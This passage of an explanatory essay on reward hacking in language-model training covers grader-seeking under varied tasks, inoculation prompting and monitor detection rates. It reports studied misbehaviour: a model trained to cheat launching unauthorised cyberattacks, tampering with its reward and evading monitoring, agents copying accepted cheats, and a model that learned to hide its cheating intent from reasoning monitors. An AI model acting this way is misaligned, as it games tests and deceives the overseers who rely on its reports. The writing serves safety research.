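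Training also can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Predictions from its equation for reward gains, which was fitted to a single run, had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. A second equation predicted whether various kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward rules.

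Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for separating the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward. In the toy model, if training is varied enough, reasoning about reward can dominate afterward even if it was very rare beforehand.

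A simplified example shows why. Suppose training consists of 1,000 steps, and each step multiplies the weight of any strategy that works in that step's environment by 1.01. At the start, a trick specific to one environment is 100 times as common as reasoning about the grader, which works in every environment. If there is only one environment, every step strengthens both strategies equally, so the trick stays 100 times as common. If the steps are split evenly among 100 environments, each with its own trick, then each trick is reinforced in only ten steps, while reasoning about the grader is reinforced in all 1,000 and ends up about 190 times as common as any one trick.

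The example assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the others. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* points out that the argument depends on this assumption. Developers commonly vary the training tasks so that no single narrow trick is worth learning. If the assumption holds, this variety may favour a model that studies graders in general.

### Permission during training

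Developers can also change what a model learns from a rewarded shortcut. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model misbehaves less in other situations if it is told during training that the shortcut is allowed, even if it still takes the shortcut. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

A likely reason is that permission changes what the reward reinforces. If the instructions forbid a shortcut and the grader rewards it anyway, training strengthens whatever made the model willing to break a rule. When the instructions allow the shortcut, taking it breaks no rule, so s for rule-breaking in the covariance equation is zero in every answer and training has no rule-breaking to select. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the related reason that permission lets a model with good motives score nearly as well as one that cares only about its score, so training is less likely to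 replace the good motives.

Permission to cheat increases cheating when a model is already in use. In Vaid's experiments, a sign that the system accepted cheating made agents cheat more on their current task. Inoculation instead permits cheating on the training task in order to prevent other misconduct later.

The model may learn a narrower lesson than the developer intended, behaving well under ordinary instructions but badly when something in the prompt resembles its training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misconduct until such a cue appears, and Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as only a partial remedy. Repairing the faulty tasks would remove the reward for cheating, but developers have to find those tasks first.

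Good behavior can also spread from one area of training to others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness to a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests of reward hacking.

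### Incentive or habit

Unlike a fare dodger, who saves the price of a ticket, a model gains nothing by passing a faulty test after training, because the result no longer changes its weights. Its cheating must therefore come from something it learned earlier, or from its instructions and the other text in its context. It may have learned to pursue whatever it predicts a grader will reward, in which case it will respond to incentives much as a human player does. Or it may repeat actions that training reinforced when a task resembles those it was trained on.

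The late version of o3 behaved like a player in a game. Both copies faced the same task and had learned about a grader, but they behaved very differently depending on what they thought the grader wanted. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have led both copies to break them at similar rates.

A model that Anthropic trained to cheat gives more ambiguous evidence. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 environments where they knew a model could cheat. In simulated tests, this "Hacker-Opus" launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it behaved no worse than an ordinary Claude model on tasks unrelated to grading or hacking, but it would do things it normally refused if a grader was clearly visible and the prompt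 said its work would be graded. It may have been pursuing a grade, or it may have learned a habit that a visible grader triggered.

Habit or imitation explains the 59 agents that cheated after a reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, and the small model that followed wrong suggestions, better than incentives do. The effects of labels in Vaid's experiments fit either explanation, because an accepted cheat gives agents both an incentive to cheat and an example to copy. An experiment could separate the two by also accepting honest reports of a faulty test. Cheating should then fall sharply if agents respond to incentives, but change little if they copy.

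The same model can also act from habit and respond to incentives. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* argues that training strengthens any pattern of thought that leads to its own reinforcement, and that considering what the grader will reward can be one of those patterns. A model would then respond to incentives because training had made this a habit. The larger gap in the later version of o3 fits this account, but one training run isn't enough to establish it.

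A penalty can deter a model that pursues its grade if the model expects to be caught and has a better option. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% on repairs. At a detection rate of 42%, the penalty must be about 2.4 times the gain to meet the deterrence condition, if cheating has no other downside. If a model cheats out of habit, announcing a penalty only adds a sentence to its prompt, so the developer has to change the training instead.

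Penalties in training can go wrong whether or not the model understands them. Vaid recounts an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. A model that understood the penalty would have reason to hide its plans, but one that didn't could learn the same behaviour, because training reinforced cheating when the written reasoning looked innocent.

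On the habit view, instructions should say what to do when a task is broken, as ImpossibleBench's strict wording did, and should be tested on each model. On the incentive view, that action should also earn credit, as it now does from OpenAI's graders. Both views are reasons to keep successful cheats out of models' sight. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would stop them from spreading.

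Models that pursue grades and models that act out of habit also need different tests. A model that pursues grades may score well only because it knows what the grader likes, so testers have to vary its beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. For a model that acts out of habit, the test has to resemble the work it will do, including any teammates' code it will see. An evaluation of lone agents would have put Luna's cheating rate at 7% and missed what happened once one accepted cheat reached the shared file.
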